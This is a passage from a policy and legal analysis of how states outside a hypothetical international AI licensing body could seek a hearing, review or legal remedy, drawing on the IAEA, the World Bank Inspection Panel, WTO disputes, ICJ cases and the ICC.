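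A rich outside state could try to become a donor. Andonova notes that powerful governments can steer international organisations through voluntary and project-based funding as well as regular contributions. Such a state might pay for a laboratory that tests models and later threaten to stop. But the body could decline the money, and the United States and China could easily replace it if it were withdrawn.

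Cutting the budget would also be a poor way to make a dangerous model safer. The budget pays for the staff who review applications and inspect data centres, so a cut would weaken the people who had warned about the model.

### Borrowing a member's vote

A friendly member could use its seat on an outsider's behalf, which is a form of surrogate accountability. How much this would achieve depends on the voting rule and on when the member acts.

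If Japan took up the refused developer's case, eight of the twelve members would have to vote for the permits, and neither the United States nor China could object. Japan would have to persuade seven other members to support a foreign company that might compete with their own, and it would use up goodwill it might need for its own companies' applications.

Stopping a dangerous licence is easier in principle. Granting one takes eight votes, so any five members can block it, as can the United States or China alone. But they must act before the council grants the licence, so in Grant and Keohane's terms this power is a check rather than accountability. Revoking a licence would also take eight votes, and the government whose company holds the licence may be able to veto the revocation.

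| What the outside state wants | When | Votes its friends need | Can the United States or China stop them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the refused chips | After the refusal | 8 | Yes |
| No licence for a dangerous model | Before the council decides | 5 to block | No |
| Withdrawal of that licence | After the council grants it | 8 | Yes |

An outside state has the best chance of influencing a licensing decision if it learns about a dangerous application early. A friendly member could alert it, unless the body's confidentiality rules forbid this. Even if that member could not win a vote, it could ask the secretariat difficult questions and have its dissent recorded.

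### Reporting to a body in which outsiders vote

The licensing body could also report to a larger organisation that includes the states it excludes. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends an annual report to the UN General Assembly, where states outside the agency can speak and vote on a resolution about its work.

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly backed the IAEA by 150 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to China Daily's *China calls on IAEA to back peaceful nuclear cooperation, diplomacy on Iran* (2026). In the debate, Iran objected that the rules against nuclear weapons were applied selectively, and China criticised the plan by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines. Both countries belong to the IAEA, but UN members outside it have the same chance to speak.

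After leaving the IAEA in 1994, North Korea could still vote on the agency's work as a UN member, but it was heavily outvoted. In 1995 it cast the only vote against a resolution on that work, which passed with 144 in favour and noted that North Korea was still breaking its agreement on nuclear inspections (United Nations, 1995). In 2004 it again cast the only opposing vote, with 123 in favour (United Nations, *General Assembly Urges Global Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, 2004).

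North Korea is a poor test of how the Assembly would treat an outsider with a good case, because it was one isolated state that most governments thought was in the wrong. If all twelve members of the licensing body belong to the UN, the other 181 UN members would be outsiders, and nearly all of them might worry about a model that could cause a global disaster.

Even a large majority in the UN General Assembly would have limited power. The IAEA is independent, and under a 1957 agreement with the UN it has to consider the Assembly's resolutions about it but does not have to obey them. The Assembly cannot dismiss the IAEA's director-general or cut its regular budget. A licensing body with the same arrangement would have to face its critics in an annual debate, but a training run could begin and end between debates.

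The Assembly could do more if the charter required it to approve the director-general or the budget. This would give outsiders real supervisory and fiscal power, but the founding members would refuse, probably because they would be handing control of the body to the countries they had excluded.

Governments already disagree about a much smaller UN role. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, over American and EU objections, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Governments disagree despite widespread interest in AI. At that year's general debate in the Assembly, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022 (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026).

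### Fees and host governments

If the licensing body charged for applications, developers in outside states would help to fund it. This would give them little power over it, because a developer that withheld its fee would not get its chips. Fees might even make the risk grievance worse. The largest AI companies are in member states and would pay the most, so a secretariat funded by fees would have a financial reason to keep them applying.

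A host government has more practical leverage. The United States, as host of the UN, prevented the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, from travelling to New York for the Assembly in 2025 and 2026 by restricting visas, Xinhua reported. If the licensing body had its headquarters in an outside state, that state could threaten to refuse visas or withdraw an office building. Members would probably anticipate this and put the headquarters in one of their own capitals, or make the host promise not to interfere. Even a successful threat would be bargaining, because hosting an organisation does not entitle a government to judge its decisions.

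### A network with nobody in charge

Governments could control frontier AI without creating a treaty body. Their national AI institutes could agree informally on which models are safe, and each government could then refuse chips to developers that failed the shared tests. This arrangement would be harder for an outside state to challenge than the twelve-member body.

The refused developer's government would not know where to complain. An informal network has no director-general to dismiss and may have no shared budget. Each institute could say it was only following the others' advice, and the government that withheld the chips could say it was exercising its right to control exports. Grant and Keohane observe that in such networks it is often unclear which organisations have delegated their powers, and the public usually sees little of what happens.

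A network might also have no charter for a critic to cite. A group of officials who exchange test results may never have made a promise to protect all people like the one in the hypothetical body's treaty.

Disagreement inside the network might still protect outsiders. Grant and Keohane think that members with different interests can restrain one another and are less likely to collude than similar members. A network of American and Chinese institutes would therefore be safer for outsiders in this respect than a network of close allies. An outsider could also lobby each national institute separately, and each answers to a government with its own laws on public information. But it would have to lobby in several capitals to change one shared decision.

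### What a charter could give outsiders

Founding members that refused to share their votes could still give outsiders some rights in the charter. International law has precedents for this. The International Criminal Court, for instance, lets non-member states contest some of its cases. The most useful rights would affect the two grievances differently.

| Right | What the licensing body would have to do | Use to a refused developer | Use to a state worried about a member's model |
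|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Publish a proposed rule or decision, then answer the main objections before adopting it | It can dispute the security findings before the refusal | It learns of the application and can send evidence of danger |
| Published reasons | Explain each decision in writing | It can compare its treatment with that of members' companies | It can see how the council answered its staff's warnings |
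| Observer seat | Let outside states attend and speak at council meetings | Its government can argue for the permits | It can question the government that wants the licence |
| Independent reviewer | Reconsider any decision that the reviewer finds broke the rules | It may get the refusal reversed | It may get the training paused, if the reviewer can order this |
| Fixed entry criteria | Admit every state that meets published conditions | Its government can join, after which approval for chips is likely | It can join and vote on later licences |

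Grant and Keohane suggest using procedures like notice and comment to involve affected people when there is no world electorate. The term comes from American administrative law, under which an agency usually has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments on it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a network of central banks and regulators, used a similar comment procedure when it revised its standards for how much capital banks must hold. The committee had members from only thirteen countries, but between 1999 and 2003 it published three rounds of proposals and invited anyone to respond. So a network can consult outsiders if it wants to. But *The Political Economy of Basle II* (Claessens, Underhill and Zhang, 2008) argued that the new standards favoured large international banks and put developing countries at some disadvantage. A comment procedure for AI licences could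 also favour large companies, because those with the biggest models would have the most lawyers and technical staff to write comments.

Published reasons take less effort to use, since a small government can read a decision it lacked the staff to contest beforehand. Reasons also make an observer seat more useful, because a delegate who knows why the staff objected to a model can ask better questions. However, members could discuss anything important in private, as the International Seabed Authority's Council did with its decision on contractors.

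Fixed entry criteria would change an outside state's position the most, because they could make it a member. In the hypothetical body, a state that has passed a licensing law and accepted inspections must still wait for a unanimous invitation. A fairer charter would oblige the council to admit it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that helping countries meet international standards could widen their access to advanced AI, so the body might also pay for technical assistance. Someone other than the council would have to decide whether a state had met the criteria. Under the Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, the existing voting members decided whether a state had met the research test.

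Only the reviewer comes close to providing accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, since the other rights on their own carry no penalty. The American legal scholar Richard Stewart makes a similar distinction in *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014). He separates decision-making rules, mechanisms that let someone demand an account and obtain a remedy, and looser measures that encourage a body to be responsive. Comment procedures and published reasons belong to the third group. They can change a decision, but the body can also read the comments and ignore them.

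### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a working example of an independent reviewer for people with no vote. The Bank's board created it in 1993, after years of protest over dams and other projects that displaced people. Its three members each serve a single five-year term and can't work for the Bank afterwards, so they have little reason to please its management.

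Two or more people can complain to the Panel if they believe a Bank project has harmed or is likely to harm them because the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel checks whether the complaint is eligible, hears from the Bank's management and recommends whether to investigate. If the board approves an investigation, the Panel visits the area, studies the Bank's files and reports what it finds. Management then proposes remedies, and the board decides what to do.

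The Panel received roughly 170 complaints in its first three decades and fully investigated about a quarter of them. The number of investigations understates its influence a little, since management sometimes fixes a problem to avoid an investigation. But many people harmed by a project will never have heard of the Panel or will be afraid to complain.

The World Bank Inspection Panel's first case concerned Arun III, a large dam planned in Nepal. Local people complained in October 1994, and the Bank withdrew from the project in August 1995. The Panel had found serious problems, but the Bank also had a new president, James Wolfensohn, who had his own doubts about the dam. In this case the complaint came before construction, while harm could still be prevented.

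A later case in China shows how a powerful government can get around the Panel. In 1999 the International Campaign for Tibet complained on behalf of local people about a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers onto land in Qinghai province. The Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies. In July 2000 China withdrew its loan request and said it would fund the project itself. The Panel had kept the Bank out of a bad project but had not protected the people who lived there. A licensing body would face the same problem if a reviewer's criticism led the United States or China to leave it and continue training.

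The Panel also has weaknesses that matter more for an AI model than for a dam. It cannot stop a project or award compensation, and the board decides what happens after its report. It judges the Bank only against the Bank's own policies. If the licensing body's rules did not require the council to consider people in outside states, a reviewer with the same mandate could find that a reckless licence had broken no rule.

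A better reviewer for AI would accept complaints from outside governments and apply the charter's promise to protect all people. Its recommendations could also stand unless every member votes against them, a rule borrowed from the UN Ombudsperson. The founding members would lose some control over their own decisions, which raises the question of whether they have any duty to accept this.

### Do founders owe outsiders a hearing?

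On the delegation view, excluded states have no right to hold the licensing body accountable, because member governments gave it its powers, pay for it and will have to defend it at home. Keohane notes that states will not fund an institution unless they keep substantial control over how it uses the money. If giving outsiders this right made the United States or China unwilling to join, there could be no licensing at all. An excluded country that feared dangerous models might then be worse off than under a body that ignored it.

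Grant and Keohane's example of petrol buyers demanding seats at OPEC meetings shows how hard it would be to decide who gets a seat. This difficulty is a strong argument against giving every affected country a vote. It is a weaker argument against giving them a right to comment or to see the reasons for decisions, because a body can listen to more people without deciding how many votes each should get.

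Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, and Keohane challenge the idea that founders' consent is enough in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They treat legitimacy as a right to rule, which gives others a reason to respect an institution's rules even when they dislike them. The continuing consent of democratic states matters on their account, but an institution must also meet three substantive tests:

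- it does not violate basic human rights
- it provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not
- it does not seriously betray its own stated goals and procedures

People need reliable information to apply these tests. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to be open enough for outside groups to check what they do, and to allow criticism of their goals as well as their performance.

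Their argument bears directly on AI licensing, because the body would expect an excluded government to accept a refusal, prevent smuggling and not help anyone build a rival supply of chips. The members' consent can explain why the members should obey, but it gives a country that never consented no obvious reason to do so. If members want outsiders to respect the body's decisions as well as fear its penalties, they need to offer reasons that outsiders can check.

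Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*. They observe that many international bodies now do the kind of work that domestic government agencies do, such as setting standards and deciding who meets them. In most democracies, an agency that refuses someone a licence has to follow certain procedures, even though the applicant did not create the agency. They use the term "global administrative law" for the principles and practices that bring transparency, participation, reasoned decisions and review to international bodies.

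The comparison fits the refused developer especially well, because it applied for a licence and lost 2,000 chips through a decision addressed to it. But Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart were partly describing a trend, and some bodies follow these practices much more than others. The principles would not bind the licensing body just because the World Bank has a complaints panel. Still, a founder who refuses outsiders any procedure is rejecting something that other international bodies have been able to operate with.

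Stewart's 2014 article is more helpful for the risk grievance. He argues that powerful states and companies dominate global regulation, which often disregards the interests of weaker groups. A decision against a group does not by itself show that the group was disregarded. If the council studied the developer's evidence, found real security flaws and refused the chips, the developer would have lost fairly. But if the council weighed a member's economic gains only against the risk to members' own citizens, it would have disregarded most of the people who could be harmed.

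On balance, outsiders have a good claim to be heard but a much weaker claim to decide. Their claim to a hearing is strongest where the body can impose serious burdens that people cannot avoid, as both grievances allege. It does not depend on the outside state having good motives or a large AI industry. Members could reasonably reply that the procedures must not defeat the body's purpose.

### Secrecy, speed and obstruction

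The founders' most serious practical worry would be confidentiality. An application might contain valuable trade secrets, and a published safety assessment might explain how to use a model to make a biological weapon. These are good reasons to withhold some information, but not to hide the existence of a licence, the size of the training run or the broad reasons for approval.

The draft treaty already lets people examine secrets without taking them away. Developers must give the Coalition Technical Body's staff supervised, on-site access to training code and data. The system logs who has seen the material, and inspectors may not remove storage devices from the facility. A reviewer could work under the same conditions and give an outside state a conclusion without the confidential details. The state would have to trust the reviewer, so it should have some say in the appointment.

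Members might also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Keohane finds that when the major multilateral organisations are secretive, it is mainly because governments press them to be. A charter could guard against this by letting the reviewer, rather than the government concerned, decide what to keep out of the published version.

The need for speed is a stronger objection to some procedures than to others. If the secretariat discovered that a widely available model could be turned into a weapon, spending two months collecting comments before acting would be reckless. Scher and colleagues let the head of the secretariat make urgent changes to the computing limits immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. The licensing body could likewise act first in an emergency and invite comments during those 30 days.

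Most licensing decisions would be slower. Even the refused developer's relatively small training run would take nearly four months, and the developer would have spent longer planning it, so two weeks for comments would be a modest delay. In a dispute over refused chips, the delay would mostly hurt the developer that asked for the review.

Obstruction is more of a problem when the complaint is about risk. A government whose companies were behind could file repeated complaints to delay a competitor's model, and it would benefit from the delay even if every complaint failed. The reviewer could screen out complaints with no evidence and limit how many each government may bring in a year. The draft treaty already limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

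Fear of criticism can also make an organisation too cautious. Grant and Keohane expected the World Bank, after criticism of its large dams, to avoid building more even where they would do good. AI reviewers could make the licensing body similarly reluctant to approve useful models. The best protection is probably to review unjustified refusals as carefully as unsafe approvals, so that refusing everything is not the safe choice for staff.

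Andonova raises nearly the opposite concern, that an organisation can accumulate so many internal procedures that they shield it from outside scrutiny. The licensing body could publish long explanations and answer every comment without changing any of its decisions. Outside states would need to check both whether the procedures existed and how often comments and reviews altered a decision.

### When the harm cannot be undone

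Even a well-designed review may come too late to address the risk grievance. The prospect of a later sanction can still deter a bad decision, but much less so when the decision has a small chance of causing an enormous disaster.

Suppose a member government expects to gain $2 billion from a training run that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and it will face a penalty only if the catastrophe happens. If it considers only money, the penalty must exceed $2 trillion to deter it, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected loss of $2 billion. No outside state could collect that much from a great power, and dismissing the director-general would be a poor substitute. Real governments also care about their citizens' lives, but they may still give too little weight to deaths abroad.

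The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, explained that in domestic law the threat of being sued deters too little when the person responsible could not pay for all the damage or might escape a lawsuit. He saw both conditions as reasons to regulate dangerous activities in advance. The licensing body would itself regulate in advance, but if it made a reckless decision, outside states would have only the weak threat of later punishment.

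Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system could permanently disempower humanity, after which nobody could hold a hearing. Less extreme disasters could also be irreversible. A developer cannot recall stolen copies of its model, and compensation does not bring back people killed by an epidemic.

One response is to punish unsafe conduct before it leads to harm. The charter could make it an offence for the council to license a model without answering its staff's warnings, or for a developer to start training before the comment period ended. A reviewer could detect these breaches within days, and the penalty could be much smaller because breaches would be much more likely to be caught.

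The charter could also delay the start of training until the deadline for complaints had passed, and let the reviewer order a pause if an outside government presented credible evidence. Such a pause is a check rather than a form of accountability, but when the harm could be irreversible, it is more useful to an outside state than the right to a thorough investigation a year later.

Short-term licences would also help. If the council had to renew a training licence every 30 days, five members could stop the run at the next renewal, whereas revoking a permanent licence would take eight votes. An outside state with new evidence would then have to persuade fewer governments. But five members, or the United States or China alone, could also end a competitor's training for commercial reasons, so the reviewer would have to examine refusals to renew as well.

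## Legal challenges open to states outside the licensing body

Even if the charter gives outside states no rights, its founding states would still have duties under their other treaties and general international law. An outside state could try to enforce those duties in court, but finding a court with jurisdiction over the right defendant is often harder than finding a rule the defendant has broken.

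### What a treaty can impose on a state that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". A third state, meaning one that is not a party to the treaty, takes on an obligation only if the parties intended this and it accepts in writing. A later convention has a similar rule for treaties that involve international organisations, and *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025) notes that the convention's drafters hardly argued about the principle.

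The licensing body could not order an outside government to pass a licensing law or admit inspectors. Refusing to sell chips to an outside state is different, because the refusal doesn't require that state to do anything. In a 1986 judgment on American actions against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless it has a specific duty to do so. A government challenging the refusal would have to find such a duty, most likely in a trade agreement.

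The hypothetical body also requires developers in outside states to hold a licence if they use members' chips. A developer can agree to this condition when it buys the chips. But if a member fined a foreign developer for training without a licence on chips the developer already owned, the developer's government could object that the member was regulating conduct abroad. Airlines made a similar objection to the EU's emissions charge and lost, partly because their aircraft landed in the EU.

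Article 34 also matters for the military strikes that Scher and colleagues would allow. The parties' promise not to treat such strikes as aggression could bind only the parties. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

The Security Council could bind outside states despite Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's binding decisions. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. If it ordered compliance with the licensing body's limits, an outside state could not use its lack of consent as a defense. The United States and China would need the other three permanent members not to veto the order, which is far from certain.

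### Suing a member at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, hears cases only between states, so the refused developer could not sue there and nobody could sue the licensing body. The developer's government would have to sue a member state for that state's own conduct, such as refusing an export or voting for a dangerous licence. If the government won, the Court could order the member to stop the unlawful conduct and repair the damage.

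An excluded state can sue a member at the International Court of Justice only if the member has accepted the Court's jurisdiction through a general declaration, a treaty clause or an agreement to litigate the particular dispute. Of the hypothetical body's five founders, Japan and the Netherlands have made general declarations, with some exceptions. A state that relies on those declarations must have made one too. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, while Nicaragua was suing it, and China and South Korea have no declaration in force.

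A treaty clause can sometimes allow a state to sue when it otherwise could not. In 2018 Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice over renewed economic sanctions. The Court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in medicine, food and parts for aircraft safety. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty. If a developer were refused a licence, its government could use a similar treaty to sue even a great power, but it might be able to do so only once, because the other state could then end the treaty.

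A government whose grievance is about risk could rely instead on customary international law, which requires each state to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. The secretariat staff's warnings would be good evidence that the member could foresee the danger. However, the ICJ has developed this duty mainly in environmental cases, so the government would have to persuade the judges that it also covers training an AI model.

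The Monetary Gold rule would probably prevent an excluded state from suing Japan, which accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, for voting to license an American model. In the 1954 Monetary Gold case, Italy claimed gold that German forces had taken from Rome during the war, arguing that Albania owed it compensation for seizing a bank. The Court refused to decide the claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania, which was not taking part, had acted unlawfully. To decide whether Japan wrongly supported a reckless American licence, the Court might likewise have to judge the United States first.

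The rule doesn't always prevent a state from suing one member of a group. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for governing the island, because the judges could assess Australia's conduct without first ruling on the conduct of the other two. An outside state could similarly sue the Netherlands over its decision to withhold chipmaking equipment, if the outside state had a legal right to that trade.

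Nicaragua's case against Germany may clarify how far the Monetary Gold rule reaches. Nicaragua accuses Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel. At a 2024 hearing, Germany argued that the Court could not judge it without first judging Israel, which was not a party to the case. In September 2026 it again asked the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). If the case goes ahead, suing a less powerful member for helping a powerful one would look more promising.

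The International Court of Justice can act quickly enough to affect a training run. It can issue binding interim orders while a case is pending, and it took only two months to refuse Nicaragua's request for such an order against Germany. But it issues these orders only if it appears to have jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China is likely to agree to a case about its most advanced models.

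### Asking the Court for an opinion

The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question without any particular state's consent, and neither the United States nor China has a veto there. In 2019 the Court answered a question about the Chagos Islands even though Britain objected that it concerned a dispute with Mauritius that Britain had never agreed to litigate. Advisory opinions aren't binding, so an excluded state would gain only an authoritative statement of the law.

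The best model for an outside state is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with very little economic power, led a coalition that persuaded the UN General Assembly to request the opinion by consensus in March 2023. At the hearings, 96 states and 11 international organisations addressed the judges. The Court held unanimously that customary international law requires states to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties.

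The Court concluded that a government may act unlawfully by granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, and that it may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. Both conclusions would help a state worried about a dangerous model. The Assembly could ask the Court what duties governments have when they license AI systems that could cause serious harm abroad. But scientists agree far less about the chance of an AI catastrophe than about the effects of greenhouse gases, so the judges might give a vaguer answer.

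The climate opinion has not made the largest emitters comply. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention. Vanuatu worked on a General Assembly resolution to put the opinion into practice, and the United States urged other governments to oppose it. The Court's view that customary duties also bind states outside the treaties now matters more, but nobody can enforce those duties against the United States.

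In an earlier opinion, issued in July 2024, the Court found Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful. That September the Assembly demanded that Israel end its presence within a year, but Israel did not. *The ICJ Opinions on Palestine* (2026), a brief from the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka, examines how such opinions can still strengthen accountability through diplomacy and domestic law.

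The climate opinion took almost 28 months from request to delivery, while the training run in the refused developer's application would last less than four months. An advisory opinion could therefore influence later licences, but it could not stop the one that prompted the request.

### Trade rules and refused chips

The refused developer's government has a better claim under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to which all five named founders and Taiwan belong. Only WTO members can bring cases, and only against other members. The rules prohibit most export and import bans. They also require a member that gives one country an advantage to give it to every other member. A system that approves chips for insiders and refuses them to outsiders appears to break both rules, so the outcome would depend on whether an exception applies.

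Trager and colleagues think the import bans and chip controls in their own proposal could both qualify as necessary to protect human life, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its goal is, how much it contributes to that goal, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the controls to pass this test if they are effective.

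Their argument relies on internationally agreed standards, which a twelve-member body might not be able to provide. In 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, WTO appeals judges refused to treat a conservation agreement's standard as international because new countries could join only if existing parties invited them by consensus. The hypothetical licensing body has almost the same entry rule.

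A 1998 ruling on shrimp would also help outsiders. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The appeals judges accepted this goal but objected that American officials had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had given rejected countries no hearing, written reasons or appeal. After the United States changed its approach, the judges upheld the ban. The government of a refused developer could likewise win a fairer procedure and still not get any chips.

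The licensing body's members would probably rely on the WTO's security exception, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States maintains that WTO judges cannot review its use of this exception. But in a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a WTO panel held that judges could check whether an emergency existed. Russia still won because the panel found that its conflict with Ukraine was such an emergency.

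Refusing chips to a friendly country with poor data centre security would be harder to justify this way, though the members could argue that advanced AI had itself created an emergency. If the Security Council had ordered the restrictions, the members would have a much easier defence, because WTO rules also exempt measures that governments take to meet their peace and security obligations under the UN Charter.

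*China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports that China complained to the WTO about American chip restrictions on 12 December 2022, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its 26 percent share of global semiconductor revenue. The US Trade Representative's office replied but kept its position on security. The WTO listed the complaint as "in consultations" at the end of 2022, and no panel is known to have ruled on it since.

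Even a ruling for China might have had no effect. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. The United States could therefore keep a ruling against it from taking effect by appealing, as National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out. The United States has since appealed a panel report on tax credits, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* lists China's complaint about such credits as pending.

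Other founders would find it harder to avoid a final ruling. The EU, China, Japan and many other WTO members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. An outside state that belongs to this arrangement, such as Brazil, could get a final ruling against China for refusing to export Chinese AI chips. In its defense, China would have to rely on a security exception that it has accused the United States of overusing.

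The usual remedy is an instruction to bring the measure into line with WTO rules, without compensation for past losses. If the losing government does not comply, the winner may get permission to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling and in 2007 gained the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not open its market. A small outside state could face the same problem after proving that a great power had unlawfully refused it chips.

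### Suing the licensing body in national courts

Most international organisations have immunity from lawsuits, so that one country's courts cannot control a body that belongs to many countries. The founding treaty could require members to grant this immunity, but under Article 34 it could not require an outside state to do so.

It is disputed whether customary law requires a state to grant immunity to an international organisation it has not joined. In 1988 a New York court refused immunity to the International Tin Council, which the United States had not joined. But in 1985 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld immunity for a claims tribunal that Iran and the United States had set up in The Hague, although the Netherlands was not a party to their agreement. The Dutch court's reasoning applies more easily to an organisation that a country has agreed to host than to one that has excluded that country.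 An outside state's courts would therefore have a reasonable basis for hearing a case against the licensing body.

Winning a lawsuit would achieve little. A court in the developer's country could declare the refusal unlawful and award damages, but it could seize only what the body owned there, which might be nothing. Courts in member states would be unlikely to enforce the judgment. The member governments also have their own immunity for acts such as voting on a licence.

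American courts have become slightly more open to cases against international organisations. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), fishermen and farmers in India sued the World Bank's private-sector arm over a coal power plant it had helped finance. The US Supreme Court ruled that such organisations generally have only the immunity that American law gives foreign governments, which doesn't cover some commercial activities. The plaintiffs still lost in 2021, when an appeals court found their case was not based on commercial activity in the United States.

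This precedent would be of little use to the refused developer. Granting or refusing a licence looks like government regulation rather than business, and the Supreme Court accepted that a founding treaty can provide for greater immunity. The case would be more useful if the licensing body sold computing power or rented out a laboratory.

European law may give the founders a reason to offer outsiders a hearing. In a 1999 case about workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity only after asking whether the workers had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. A licensing body could therefore have a stronger claim to immunity if it had an independent reviewer than if it had no complaints procedure.

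A developer could also challenge an export refusal in the courts of the member government that issued it, much as Yassin Kadi sued the EU over his frozen money. A judge might cancel the refusal and tell officials to reconsider. The odds vary by country, and some courts might hear only the company that wanted to sell the chips. This route is weak against the United States, the most important government in this context, because American law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

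### Countermeasures

A state that has no court to hear its claim can sometimes enforce the law itself. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for this in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. If an organisation unlawfully injures a state, the articles allow the state to take countermeasures, which means suspending a duty it owes the organisation until the organisation complies. The articles are not a treaty, and it is uncertain how many of them reflect customary law.

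Before taking countermeasures, a state must demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force or violate basic human rights. A member's countermeasures must also be consistent with the organisation's rules, and the member can take them only if it has no other suitable way to secure compliance. These extra limits don't apply to non-members, so an excluded state has slightly more legal freedom to take countermeasures.

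The outside state would have little use for the freedom to suspend its obligations to the licensing body because it probably has almost none. If it hosted one of the body's offices, it could perhaps suspend a promised tax exemption. It could respond more forcefully to the body's members, for instance by ceasing to protect their companies' patents. But WTO members have promised to go through the WTO before retaliating over trade.

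Under the 2011 articles, a member can also be responsible if it avoids one of its own obligations by causing the organisation to do something that the member could not lawfully do itself. For example, a government that had promised to sell chips to a country might still be responsible if it arranged for the licensing body to block the sale.

A countermeasure is lawful only if the other side has broken the law, and the state taking it must decide for itself whether that has happened. If a court later finds that it was wrong, it may have to pay compensation. The refused developer's government would take a large risk by acting before it had established any right to the chips.

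### How a charter can give non-members standing

The Vienna Convention lets a treaty give rights to states outside it if its parties intend this. If the parties mean such a right to be permanent, they cannot later withdraw it without the outside states' consent. A charter could therefore give outside states standing, the right to bring a complaint before a court or reviewer, rather than only promise them sympathetic treatment.

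The statute of the International Criminal Court allows some countries that have not joined to challenge cases before the Court. The Court can try a non-member's citizens for war crimes and other serious crimes committed on a member's territory. A non-member with jurisdiction over a case can argue that the Court should not hear it because its own authorities are dealing with it. A state whose acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction is required can also make a challenge.

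Libya, which is not a member, used this right successfully in 2013, when judges ruled that the Court could not try Abdullah al-Senussi, Muammar Gaddafi's former intelligence chief, because Libya was prosecuting him. On 2 November 2026 the ICC (2026) again invited Libya's views, this time on whether the Court should try Osama Elmasry Njeem, whom it suspects of crimes at a prison in Tripoli. Libya has until 29 January 2027 to respond.

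In September 2024, Israel contested the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over its leaders, arguing that Palestine is not a state and that judges must examine what powers it actually has (Israel, 2024). According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICC Palestine Case in the Aftermath of the Arrest Warrants Decisions*, the prosecutor replied that Israel had no standing because its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction was no longer "required" once Palestine had joined. On 21 November, the judges rejected the challenge and issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant.

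In April 2025, the appeals judges reversed that rejection and told the lower chamber to rule on the substance of Israel's challenge (ICC, 2025). The warrants remained in force. Israel also argued that the prosecutor should have sent a new notification after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which would have given Israel another chance to take over the investigation. It lost that appeal by three votes to two in December 2025.

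Writers disagree about how fairly the Court has treated Israel. Just Security's *Hollowing Out Complementarity* argues that the December ruling gave non-members too little protection, since Israel could not learn from a 2021 notice about earlier events what it needed to investigate in 2024. One dissenting judge wrote that the Court should respect national investigations "with particular rigour" when a non-member is involved. In response to complaints like this, Opinio Juris' *The Appeals Chamber Decides Israel’s Appeals* (2025) argues that Israel now knows the accusations and can stop the prosecutions by genuinely investigating substantially the same conduct.

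In June 2026, Israel asked the Court to cancel the Netanyahu warrant, according to Shorouk News (2026). Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (2026) criticized prosecutors for still not having asked judges to confirm the charges by August. The Court appears not to have ruled on Palestine's statehood by late November, more than two years after Israel filed its challenge. Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (2026) carries the abstract of an article arguing that the Court had never examined that question on its merits.

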